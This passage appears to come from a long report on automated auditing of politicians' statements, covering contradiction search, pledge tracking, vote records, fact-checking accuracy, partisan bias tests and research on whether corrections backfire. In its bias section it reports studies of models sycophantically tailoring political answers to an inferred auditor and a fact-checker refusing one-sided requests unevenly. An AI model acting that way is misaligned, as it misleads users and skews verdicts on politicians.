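To keep the task simple, Sagimbayeva and colleagues assume that the same person or party made both statements in their benchmark of political statements on the same day. They acknowledge that time and context strongly affect what people see as inconsistent. For example, a promise from before a pandemic may be impossible to keep afterward. The assumption removes the hardest part of a real audit, where the statements may be years apart and much of the argument is about what happened in between.

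Their example of the German Greens shows the difficulty. On its website, the party had rejected arms deliveries to war zones. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Green foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said there would be no backing down on arms deliveries to Ukraine. Hardly anyone would dispute the inconsistency if both statements had come on the same day, but a war had started between them. In the same website passage, the party also supported every country's right to self-defense, so a defender could say that it had kept one principle and given up another that now conflicted with it. A critic could answer that the party's general rule against arming war zones was meant for exactly this kind of case.

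An auditor can date the statements and look up what happened between them. It then has to decide whether those events bear on the politician's original reasons, which the politician often never gave. If Pruitt came to favor closing hospitals after new figures on ambulance journeys came out, nothing in the text shows whether the figures persuaded her or she needed an excuse.

Asking the model to look for justifications is also risky, because over several years there is nearly always a court ruling or a budget crisis to cite. When Sami and colleagues gave the model search tools, its best F1 on the government policies fell from 0.84 to 0.69, which they attribute partly to the extra material letting the model explain real conflicts away. An auditor that excuses changes of position could excuse nearly every politician, or mainly those whose reasons get the most news coverage.

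It seems safer for the auditor to report that a position changed, give both dates, and quote any explanation the politician offered. Readers can then decide whether the reason was good enough, and research on voters suggests that their policy preferences affect that decision. Claims with "always" or "never", like Pruitt's, are easier to audit because no later event can make them true.

### Finding the pair

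All these tests begin with two statements side by side, or with a modest set of documents. A politician's record is much larger. Suppose Pruitt's archive holds 5,000 statements. Each could be paired with 4,999 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice:

5,000 × 4,999 / 2 = 12,497,500 pairs

In Sami and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 judged 490 pairs in 73 seconds with ten requests running at once. At that speed, processing Pruitt's archive would take about three weeks.

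A live auditor compares each new sentence only with the 5,000 old ones, but that would still take over 12 minutes per sentence. If a quick search first narrows the 5,000 to 25 candidates, judging them takes about four seconds.

The quick search usually turns each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. It easily finds statements on the same subject, but a contradicting one may use quite different words. Sami and colleagues therefore have a model write an imaginary opposite of each clause, then favor candidates that resemble it. For "I oppose closing rural hospitals", this might be "Small hospitals that can't fill their beds should shut". On the government policies, this method raised the share of planted contradictions that appeared among the top 20 candidates from 81 to 88 percent. The whole process cut about 1.5 million possible pairs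 to 31,000 and then to 490, and lost 8 of the 100 planted contradictions.

Sagimbayeva and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by topic. That would work well for direct reversals but badly for many value inconsistencies, because the two statements often concern different topics. A search for statements about data privacy may miss a conflicting one about advertising. An auditor built this way would make politicians seem more faithful to their principles than they are.

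People also find it harder to search for inconsistencies than to judge them. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues noticed this while building a tool that looks for facts in Wikipedia that contradict other facts there, which they describe in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025). Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found about 65 percent more inconsistencies per hour with the tool than with search engines, chatbots or other methods they preferred. The trial was small and used articles already known to contain several inconsistencies, but it supports using such software to find possible inconsistencies for an editor to judge.

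### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the search leaves 10,000 pairs, and 100 of them are inconsistent. The system has a recall of 90 percent, so it flags 90 of the 100. It also has a false-positive rate of 5 percent, so it wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 pairs. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are correct.

If the false-positive rate were 0.5 percent, there would be about 50 wrong flags alongside the 90 right ones, and about 65 percent of the flags would be right. The general formula is:

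precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate, the share of pairs that are truly inconsistent, is 1 percent here. In the benchmark it was 69 percent, since 484 of the 698 pairs carried one of the three inconsistency labels. The system with the 5 percent false-positive rate would have a precision of about 98 percent on the benchmark. That figure would be accurate for the benchmark, but an operator who advertised it would badly mislead the public about the flags on its screens. Without a search to narrow down the pairs, even a 0.5 percent false-positive rate would produce about 62,000 wrong flags across all 12.5 million pairs in Pruitt's archive.

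False positives also put consistent politicians at a disadvantage. If Pruitt has 100 real inconsistencies among 10,000 pairs of statements and her opponent has 10 among the same number, a system with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent would flag Pruitt about 140 times and her opponent about 59 times. Pruitt would have ten times as many real inconsistencies but less than two and a half times as many flags, and about 85 percent of her opponent's flags would be wrong. Publishing raw flag counts would therefore make politicians look closer in consistency than they are.

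Tests on real documents also give reason for caution. Semnani and colleagues ran their tool on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those, or about half. Sami and colleagues ran their system on 27 volumes of the US Defense Department's personnel policies, with no contradictions planted in them. It flagged 30 candidates, two of which survived a vote by four models and a manual check.

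One way to remove wrong flags is to compare several models, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to pick out cases for people to review. But an operator shouldn't require the models to be unanimous. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) describes a search for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. No confirmed contradiction turned up with every model and every set of instructions, so requiring unanimity would have discarded them all.

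The remaining option is human review. If each flag took five minutes, an editor would need about 49 hours to review the 585 flags and about 12 hours to review the 140. An editor couldn't finish either set during a debate, but could review conflicts among old statements beforehand.

### Promises against actions

A promise can conflict with what a government does over several years, so a single comparison isn't enough. *PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built with Full Fact, that creates a timeline for each promise. It searches the web for a pledge such as banning trail hunting, uses what it finds to write more specific questions, and searches again. A language model, GPT-4o, then extracts dated events from the articles and discards those that give no sign of progress or failure. A fact-checker reviewed 1,559 extracted events for 50 pledges and found only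 about 27 percent useful.

Two Full Fact staff members tried the system in their daily work from June to September 2025, on 68 pledges from Labour's 2024 manifesto. They judged 513 events and found 152 useful. The system's filter kept about 110 events, of which 84 were useful, and discarded the other 68 useful ones, giving a precision of 0.764, a recall of 0.553 and an F1 of 0.641. The recall figure covers only events the system had already found, so its recall of everything that happened is presumably lower. Both evaluators co-wrote the paper.

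Still, PledgeTracker did better than Google Search and GPT-4o with web search when the fact-checkers judged the web pages that each tool returned for 13 of the monitoring requests. Its F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.23 for Google Search and 0.03 for GPT-4o. Only one of the 61 pages GPT-4o returned was from the right week. PledgeTracker also alerted the staff to a little-reported High Court ruling on taxing private school fees, and they updated the page for that pledge. Its descriptions of events sometimes didn't match the source, so each entry has a link that a fact-checker can follow.

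Full Fact's staff, rather than PledgeTracker, judge whether the government has kept its promises. They do this in the Government Tracker, which the charity launched in November 2024. JournalismAI's *Full Fact*, a case study from a journalism project at the London School of Economics, reports that the staff identified about 300 trackable pledges in the Labour manifesto. Early on, the AI model used by Full Fact and Cambridge University treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as progress on a national education pledge. The two organizations raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 80 percent, and fact-checkers review all of its output before publication.

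Full Fact's labels are cautious. It told subscribers by email that it had moved the pledge to end the use of hotels for asylum seekers from "Wait and see" to "Appears off track", after the number of hotels in use had gone up. Calling the pledge "broken" would be premature because its deadline hasn't passed.

Vague wording is often a bigger obstacle than missing evidence. Full Fact's *Our new Government Tracker is live* cites the pledge to raise confidence in the police as one that needed a clearer measure. It also mentions the dispute over employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax that the government increased after the election. Critics accused Labour of breaking its word, and the dispute was partly about what the original pledge had covered. An auditing system would have to choose one reading of the manifesto before it could judge the case, and that choice would largely decide the verdict.

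A law can also include a promise but leave its delivery to a later decree. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, had a language model compare Greek ministers' promises with the text of three laws. It classified two promises as fulfilled, two as contradicted and five as deferred in this way. Nine promises are too few to show much about Greece, and legal experts have not yet checked the model's answers. But "deferred" is a useful label, because a system limited to "kept" and "broken" would have to mislabel those five.

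### Words against votes

Digital Democracy, which the California news organization CalMatters relaunched in 2024, is probably the most developed system for comparing politicians' words with their votes. According to Cal Poly's *Digital Democracy Transforming Legislative Transparency and Civic Engagement in California*, it holds every word spoken in the legislature's public hearings and floor sessions, along with bills, votes, campaign donations, gifts and travel. CalMatters' *About Digital Democracy* describes an AI tool that scans the database and suggests story ideas to reporters. A journalist investigates these tips before anything appears on any of the 120 legislators' pages.

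A politician who takes money from a hospital chain and then votes to end a subsidy for its small rivals is inconsistent only if she has said something that conflicts with the donation or the vote, such as a promise not to take the industry's money. Voters may well want to know about both even if she hasn't. The donation suggests a motive for the vote, which is much harder to establish than a contradiction.

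Digital Democracy's own data show that votes can be misleading, even though they look like firmer evidence. CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* describes a bill with 22 senators from both parties as co-authors, probably enough to get it through the full Senate. Nobody voted against it in committee, but it died there because four Democrats didn't vote. In Digital Democracy's database of about a million votes by current legislators since 2017, Democrats voted "no" less than 1 percent of the time.

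Legislators can oppose a bill by not voting on it, which LAist reports they call "laying off" the bill. A missing vote has the same effect as a "no", but the record doesn't show whether the legislator withheld it deliberately or was absent. The average Democrat missed close to 100 votes on bills in a single year. An auditing system that looked only for "no" votes would find almost no evidence of inconsistency in legislators who lay off bills. If it counted every missing vote as opposition, it would wrongly flag legislators who were out sick.

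Procedural votes can also mislead an auditing system. In the US Senate, a majority leader who supports a bill sometimes votes against ending debate on it when the motion is about to fail, because only a senator on the winning side can ask for the vote to be held again. A system that compared this vote with the leader's speeches would report a contradiction, even though the vote was only a tactic. Similarly, a legislator may vote to send a bill back to committee either to kill it or to fix it.

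Some bills bundle many subjects, like Pruitt's 900-page budget. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that Greek governments often tuck amendments into bills on unrelated subjects. A separate vote on the hospital clause, if there was one, would be much better evidence of Pruitt's position. Without one, an auditor can fairly say that she voted for a budget that ended the subsidy, which is a weaker claim than that she opposes the subsidy.

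Speeches about a bill can help explain a vote, but models sometimes misread them. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o often mistook criticism for opposition when predicting votes in the European Parliament from speeches. One speaker called a policy's implementation "disappointing and slow" and added that "we must move forward together". GPT-4o predicted a vote against, but the speaker voted in favor. An auditing system that made the same mistake would report that the speaker had opposed the policy and then voted for it.

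The California and Greek cases suggest that comparing words with actions can be difficult even when a written record of the action exists, contrary to what Sagimbayeva and colleagues hope. A roll call records how someone voted, but the auditor also needs to know what kind of vote it was and what else was in the bill, and it may still have to ask the legislator why they voted that way.

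## How accurate fast fact-checking verdicts are

Joan Pruitt's old interviews and votes can show that she changed her position on rural hospitals, but not whether any have closed. To check that, the auditor has to find a published fact check or gather evidence and reach its own verdict. Software is good at finding old fact checks. It has become much better at judging new claims, but the evidence for that is thinner, and one of the best-known accuracy scores mostly measures how well a model copies an old verdict.

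### Matching an old check or judging afresh

Claim-matching software ranks claims that fact-checkers have already rated by how close they are in meaning to a new claim, then decides whether the closest one makes the same claim. If it does, the auditor can show the old verdict almost at once, with a link to a journalist's reasoning. AI Singapore's *Building Fact-Checking Systems* (2025) describes matching as a shortcut that leaves the slower work of retrieving evidence for claims without a match. The software can also match a claim to a fact check in another language.

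Finding the right fact-check is fairly easy when one exists. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, searched summaries of 24,451 PolitiFact articles for the article on each claim they tested. The right one was among the top three results 96 percent of the time. But PolitiFact had checked all of those claims, whereas Duke's Squash rarely found a match in live speech. Storing checks from several outlets helps, because outlets seldom cover the same claims. Arya and colleagues cite a study in which only 6.5 percent of claims matched between PolitiFact and Snopes from 2016 to 2022.

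Judging a claim from scratch takes more steps. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plans web searches, summarizes the pages it finds and combines the summaries, and can search again before giving a verdict. The model, Qwen3-4B, is tiny by current standards, yet the system got 76.4 percent of verdicts right on AVeriTeC, a standard collection of real claims. That beat earlier systems built on much larger models, so a well-organized search can do much to make up for a smaller model.

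*Fathom*, a 2025 fact-checking pipeline from the University of New Brunswick, took under 22 seconds per claim on average. It scored low in that year's AVeriTeC contest, with 0.34 on the development claims and 0.20 on the test claims. Those scores reflect the evidence a system finds as well as its verdicts, so they aren't comparable with ClaimCheck's.

Both approaches predate chatbots. In *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) surveyed them as tools for professionals, who would still make the final decision. If an AI auditor publishes its verdicts within seconds, no professional makes that decision.

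### New, vague and technically true claims

If a claim is new, a matching system should return nothing, which does no harm. But a near match can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose a newspaper rated "no rural hospital has closed" as true before the first closure in Pruitt's state. A system that ignored dates would apply that verdict to her later statement in the debate, and viewers would see a false claim rated as true.

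A system that judges afresh can make the same mistake, because its model was trained before the change. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff among them. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. The study focuses on how models fail to use available evidence even when they can search. It counts outdated answers separately from other errors, and records how often a model relies on the snippets in a results list without opening any page. In Pruitt's case, the auditor could still report the old number of hospitals even if the health department's register were the top search result.

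Tests on recent claims can hide this weakness. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) closely examines four claims from fact checks published in late 2025, after the training cutoffs of the six models it studied. All six models wrote fact checks suspiciously similar to the published ones. The claims were new, but they concerned past events or established policies that could have been covered in the models' training data. To learn how an auditor will handle a live debate, an operator needs to test it on claims about new facts.

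The choice of score matters too. *CAAFC* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3, when given outside evidence, reached an accuracy of 0.91 on 196 claims published after the model's release. Macro-F1, which weights each verdict equally, was only 0.69, which suggests that the system did much worse on the rarer verdict. That verdict was presumably "true", since fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, and performance on true claims matters a lot to politicians who have told the truth.

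Vague claims cause a different problem, because a matching system may find several old checks that resemble the claim but disagree with one another. "Hospital closures have stopped", for example, could refer to the past month or the past decade. IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026) reports that Veracity, a tool from a team co-led by Jean-François Godbout of the Université de Montréal, also has trouble when a question depends on a time period that the user hasn't given. The Canadian Senate added Veracity to the resources for senators and their staff in May 2026. The tool gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 percent, with an explanation and a list of sources, but its results can vary slightly when someone submits the same claim twice. Godbout's team designed it never to call a claim "completely false". It instead reports that it couldn't verify the information, that the sources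 are unreliable, or that the claim is probably inaccurate.

Claims that are technically true but misleading may be the hardest for software to judge. Suppose Pruitt says that the state spends more on rural hospitals than ever before. That is true in dollars, but after adjusting for inflation, the state spends less than it used to. PolitiFact uses the label "Half True" for statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details. If a fact-checker has already covered the claim, matching it to the old article works very well, because the article explains what is missing. A system that checks the claim from scratch may find the official spending figure, which is consistent with what Pruitt said, and answer "supported".

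In a 2023 study cited by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-3, an early model, was right on nearly 70 percent of PolitiFact claims when the only choices were true and false. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, its accuracy was lower, ranging from 10 percent for "True" claims to 47 percent for "Mostly True" ones.

### RealTiCheck's test on day-old claims

In November 2026, Arya and colleagues published the most relevant test of both speed and accuracy. Their system, RealTiCheck, searches the web for material on a claim, has language models assess each piece, and combines the results into a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim.

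On existing benchmarks, the system reached a macro-F1 of 0.81, ahead of comparable earlier systems. The choice of sources made a large difference, and relevance mattered more than whether a source was mainstream. Macro-F1 improved by 5.9 percent when the evidence was limited to mainstream news, by 14.7 percent when it was limited to documents relevant to the claim, and by 19.1 percent when both limits were applied.

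The team then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. Comparing a fast auditor with these professionals is fair because they had the same gaps in their evidence. But the comparison measures agreement with experts working under pressure, and later reporting may have proved some of them wrong.

RealTiCheck labels a claim "supported" if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. The label had a precision of 0.88 with the threshold at 75 percent, and an F1 of 0.83 with the threshold at 25 percent. F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers all agreed, so some of the system's apparent errors were on claims the fact-checkers disagreed about. Taking a simple majority of the evidence, as LiveFC does, often gave worse results than a well-chosen threshold.

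These are good scores for claims that new, but all three describe the "supported" label. They don't directly show how often RealTiCheck was right when it withheld that label, and withholding it is what would embarrass a politician.

### Who pays for a strict threshold

A hypothetical debate with 100 claims, 60 true and 40 false, shows why the difference matters. The counts below reproduce the published precision of 0.88 and F1 of 0.83, but the mix of true and false claims and the number of true claims that pass the strict threshold are assumptions.

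| Outcome | 75% threshold | 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True claims labeled "supported" | 30 | 54 |
| False claims labeled "supported" | 4 | 16 |
| True claims labeled "not supported" | 30 | 6 |
| False claims labeled "not supported" | 36 | 24 |

At the strict setting, viewers can trust the label "supported", because only 4 of the 34 claims that receive it are false. But the auditor also marks half of all true claims "not supported", and these account for 30 of its 66 "not supported" verdicts. The lenient setting reduces those 30 errors to 6 but increases the number of false claims marked "supported" from 4 to 16.

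Arya and colleagues suggest that users might minimize false positives in routine work and maximize recall during high-stakes events. Operators should be careful with this advice because its effect depends on which label counts as positive. If it is the "supported" label, as in the published scores, a false positive is a false claim that the system approved. An operator who wants to avoid false accusations would then need to maximize recall instead of minimizing false positives.

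An on-screen verdict of "not supported" may mean that the evidence contradicts the claim or only that nobody has written about it yet, but many viewers will read it as "false". For example, if Pruitt mentions a hospital that reopened that afternoon, the search may find nothing. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), a paper by the developers of an earlier system, says that errors could hurt people mentioned in the claims and that nobody should use the system without human supervision.

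An auditor could use two thresholds, labeling a claim "supported" when at least 75 percent of the evidence agrees, "disputed" when less than 25 percent does, and "unverifiable" in between. In the invented debate, it would give verdicts on 64 claims and get 54 (84 percent) right, compared with 66 percent at the strict setting alone and 78 percent at the lenient one. It would label only 4 false claims supported and 6 true ones disputed. The other 36 claims would get no verdict, which would make the broadcast less engaging, but the gain in accuracy seems well worth it.

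### What the PolitiFact comparison measured

DeVerna and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on political claims. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024, and asked the models to rate each one using PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The newest models tested date from March 2025, so the results are for systems that are now well over a year and a half old.

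Working from memory, the standard models reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Some of those low scores may reflect caution, since the models could answer "Not Enough Information", which matched none of PolitiFact's ratings and so was always marked wrong. Models built to reason at length scored just 0.06 higher on average, and one scored slightly lower than its standard counterpart.

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its 6,137 fact checks. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46 percent of cases, so it was often looking up the answer. An earlier test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), removed PolitiFact from the search results to prevent this.

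The models improved most when DeVerna and colleagues gave each one the most similar summaries from their own database of PolitiFact articles. The best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The team concludes that the models reason adequately and are limited mainly by access to the right information.

The 0.90 is an excellent result for claim matching but weak evidence of how well a model would judge a claim from sources such as a closure register and two news reports. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was nearly always among those supplied, so a model could score well by picking the matching summary and copying its label. To test a model's own judgment, the team would have had to remove the verdicts. The team does say that most of the claims were old and that breaking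 news could be harder.

It still makes sense for operators to keep a well-stocked archive of fact-checks and search it first. But the low scores of models answering from memory are weak evidence against a 2026 auditor that searches the web. RealTiCheck is a better guide to that kind of auditor, even though its test used a simpler pair of labels.

### When the model doesn't know

No archive or search covers everything, so an auditor needs to be able to return no verdict. Models differ enormously in how readily they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it with questions on law, health, business and other subjects. What it calls the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct:

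hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate is 100 percent for a model that always guesses and never gets partial credit, and zero for one that always responds "I don't know." Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 percent.

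Suppose a debate contains 20 claims that the auditor's model can't judge correctly. The auditor would publish about 12 wrong verdicts if the model gave wrong answers on 59 percent of those claims, and about one if it did so on 4 percent.

More knowledgeable models don't necessarily guess less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From that and the other published figures, one can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

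| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers by far the most questions correctly, so a voter asking private questions might well prefer it. An operator who publishes accusations has reason to prefer Argon, which answers only half the questions but is hardly ever wrong when it does.

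These questions test memory of general subjects, and an auditor with web search could settle more claims. The rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 to 51 percent between one model and the next, on an older version of the test. An operator would therefore need to measure the rate again, using political claims, whenever the model changes.

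A fact-checker can also be too cautious. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested one built on Llama 3.1, which answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half the claims when it had no sources. The same study cites earlier work in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave no verdict on only 1 to 8 percent of claims. An auditor that abstains on half of what politicians say won't keep an audience. It is still a better starting point than one that never abstains, because an editor can fill in a missing verdict before anyone is wrongly accused.

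### Caulfield's case that machines now do this well

Mike Caulfield, who has spent about eight years building automated fact-checkers, thinks the debate over whether machines can check facts is over. He bases this on the overnight check of 82 photos described earlier. He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely AI-driven process.

In one impressive example, the agent checked a post that supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. It identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would come out in June 2005. It also found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years.

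Another case is closer to a political half-truth. A post blamed John F. Kennedy's death on his back brace and included a picture of him being strapped into it. The agent reported separately that the picture was made or edited with AI, that Kennedy did wear a brace, and that a published medical review treats its role in his death as disputed. Caulfield had spent about thirty seconds adding the watermark check for that picture by hand.

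There are several reasons not to apply this directly to a debate. Caulfield graded his own tool and gave no error count. The agent also had all night to work. If the run lasted eight hours, it averaged about six minutes per photo, which is fast for a fact check but too slow for a caption under a live speech. And a search can often find a photo's origin, but the truth of "no rural hospital has closed" may depend on whether a hospital that became a day clinic counts as closed, and a search can't settle what Pruitt meant by the word.

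Caulfield also says that AI should do the research while people supervise and validate the results. He is probably right, and both RealTiCheck's scores and the improvement in models since the PolitiFact comparison support this view. The case for letting an auditor publish unchecked verdicts on politicians is much weaker. Even at RealTiCheck's strict setting, about one in eight of its "supported" labels was wrong by the professionals' judgment. Those claims were up to a day old, and a live auditor would have less evidence to work with.

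### Whether the speaker's party changes the verdict

Disputing more Republican claims than Democratic ones doesn't prove an auditor is biased, since one side may have made more false claims that night. A speaker-swap test avoids this problem by changing only the name attached to a claim.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) has a good design for such a test. It takes posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and shows each one to a language model four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name, whoever really wrote it. The effect of a name is a simple difference:

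effect of a name = rating with the name − rating with no name

The model in this study rates posts while playing Spanish voters, so the results measure approval. To test an auditor, one could replace the rating with a verdict, counting "supported" as 1 and "disputed" as 0. Suppose the same 100 claims get 60 "supported" verdicts with no name, 59 under a Democrat's name and 51 under a Republican's. The effects would be −0.01 and −0.09, and this gap between the parties would be a problem for the operator.

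Direct evidence on verdicts is scarce. The closest test is in *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), which had models judge political statements as true or false with and without the speaker's name and party. Adding party labels changed the models' accuracy but did little to help them spot false statements. The test used only the real speaker's details, never another speaker's, so it can't separate prejudice from useful information. A speaker's long record of false claims, for example, may be a good reason for doubt.

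Other studies suggest that naming a speaker or party could affect a model's verdicts. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings of 4,800 statements from four models. The models agreed closely when they saw only the text, but this agreement broke down when the researchers named a source, such as a person of a particular nationality. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested false claims involving pairs of German parties. GPT rejected them most often when the far-right AfD was one of the pair, and less often when the parties were politically close, such as the SPD and Die Linke. An auditor with that pattern would catch more falsehoods about some parties than about others.

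Bias can also affect the steps before the verdict. The Llama fact-checker in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* refused to write passages supporting certain claims, including some about Donald Trump, far more often than it refused to write passages criticizing them. The final verdicts barely changed, apparently because the system retrieved very similar documents either way. But an auditor that showed viewers its reasoning would still present a one-sided case.

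Testers have to be careful about what they reveal about themselves. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models which answer the person asking a political question wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models guessed 75 percent of the time that it was the answer Democrats prefer. That fell to 19 percent when the prompt described a conservative Republican. The models' own answers also shifted with the description. A swap test should therefore use the exact instructions the auditor runs on in public, because a prompt that mentions a party watchdog or a university study could change the result.

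A name-swap test also needs a baseline. Veracity's results vary a little even when the input stays the same, so testers should run each claim several times under the same name and count only the flips beyond that variation. Many claims can't be swapped because their truth depends on the speaker. "I have never voted for a tax increase" may be true of Pruitt and false of her opponent. To test a consistency audit, the tester would have to attribute the same two statements and the same vote first to an invented Democrat and then to an invented Republican.

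Hiding the speaker's name from the model may help with claims about the economy or crime, but searching for the quotation will often reveal it. Hiding the name also wouldn't correct a slant in the evidence. DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT models with search mostly cited highly credible sources that leaned left, even after the team excluded PolitiFact. They couldn't tell whether the models, the search engines or the supply of reliable news caused this.

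If its sources are wrong about an issue, the auditor will dispute a true claim about that issue no matter who makes the claim. It would pass any test that checks whether its verdict changes when the speaker is swapped, but most of the wrong verdicts would still fall on whichever party makes that claim more often. To detect this, an operator would need to collect claims from both parties that later evidence has settled and compare how often the auditor disputed each party's true claims.

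## Whether corrections inform people or backfire

A correction tells people that a claim they have encountered is false or misleading. For much of the 2010s, many researchers and journalists feared that corrections often had a backfire effect that strengthened people's belief in the corrected claim. If that were common, an auditor that rightly marked Joan Pruitt's "not one has closed" as disputed would make her supporters more certain that no hospital had closed, and making the auditor more accurate wouldn't help.

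Strong evidence now indicates that corrections usually make beliefs more accurate rather than backfiring, even among a politician's supporters. But much of the gain fades within weeks, and corrections do little to change what people think of the politician.

### The experiments on Iraq and tax cuts

The idea that corrections can backfire spread from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In fall 2005, they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the story also described a CIA report that Saddam Hussein had no stockpiles of illicit weapons when the United States invaded. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

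Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who saw no correction agreed, compared with 64 percent of those who saw one. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22 to 13 percent. The two groups included only 33 conservatives in total, so if about four of them had answered differently, most of the gap between 32 and 64 percent would have disappeared.

Nyhan and Reifler also fitted an equation to all 130 answers, with ideology running from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative):

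effect of the correction = 0.24 + 0.36 × ideology

The equation gives a drop in belief of about 0.8 points on the five-point scale for a very liberal student and a rise of about 1.3 for a very conservative one. It assumes that each step to the right in political ideology changes the effect by the same amount, so the estimate for the most conservative students depends partly on how everyone else answered.

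In the spring of 2006, Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students and got the opposite result on Iraq. The correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They suggested several reasons, including a simpler question and the Bush administration's own retreat from weapons as the justification for the war. Among the 34 students who called Iraq the country's most important problem, the correction still failed with conservatives. But only eight of those students were right of center, and Nyhan and Reifler acknowledged that the data could barely support this analysis.

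A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired among conservatives, whose agreement with the claim rose from 36 to 67 percent. Another correction told students that Bush had limited federal funding for stem cell research but had not banned the research. It reduced belief in a ban among conservatives and centrists but had no clear effect on liberals, who were the most likely to want to believe in one. Attributing the stories to the New York Times or to Fox News made no detectable difference.

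The backfire effect appeared in two of five experiments, counting one that the paper mentions only in a footnote, and both times it appeared in a subgroup of students at one university. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complains that journalists and others took this to mean that all corrections are counterproductive, which the experiments did not show.

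### Why the effect failed to reappear

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter made the largest attempt to replicate the backfire effect. Poynter (2016) reported on an early draft, in which 8,100 people saw corrections on 36 topics and only the correction about weapons in Iraq backfired. With that many tests, a single such result could easily be chance. The published version, from 2019, covered 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. Wood and Porter chose issues on which the theory predicted backfiring, and no correction backfired. On about 80 percent of the issues, people's ideology affected how much they changed their views, making some move less toward the correct view.

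Wood later took part in a study with fact-checking organizations in four countries that also found no backfire. He recalled in a report by the IET, a British engineering institution, that when he began this work, the consensus was that corrections entrenched false beliefs.

Poor measurement is one explanation for the earlier backfire results. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the studies on both sides and found that most backfires came from studies that measured a belief with a single question. Backfires appeared with 37 percent of single-question measures and 8 percent of measures that combined several questions. A single question is a noisy measure because people misread it, answer carelessly or have no settled view.

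Random variation in survey answers can make a successful correction look as if it backfired. Suppose a voter's answers about a claim vary from day to day between 1 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and average 3. The voter happens to answer 1, then reads a correction that lowers the average to 2. The next answer will probably be about 2, so the voter's measured belief rises by a point even though the correction worked. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can't explain the 2005 result, because Nyhan and Reifler measured each student's belief only once, but it could explain backfires in studies that measured beliefs before and after a correction.

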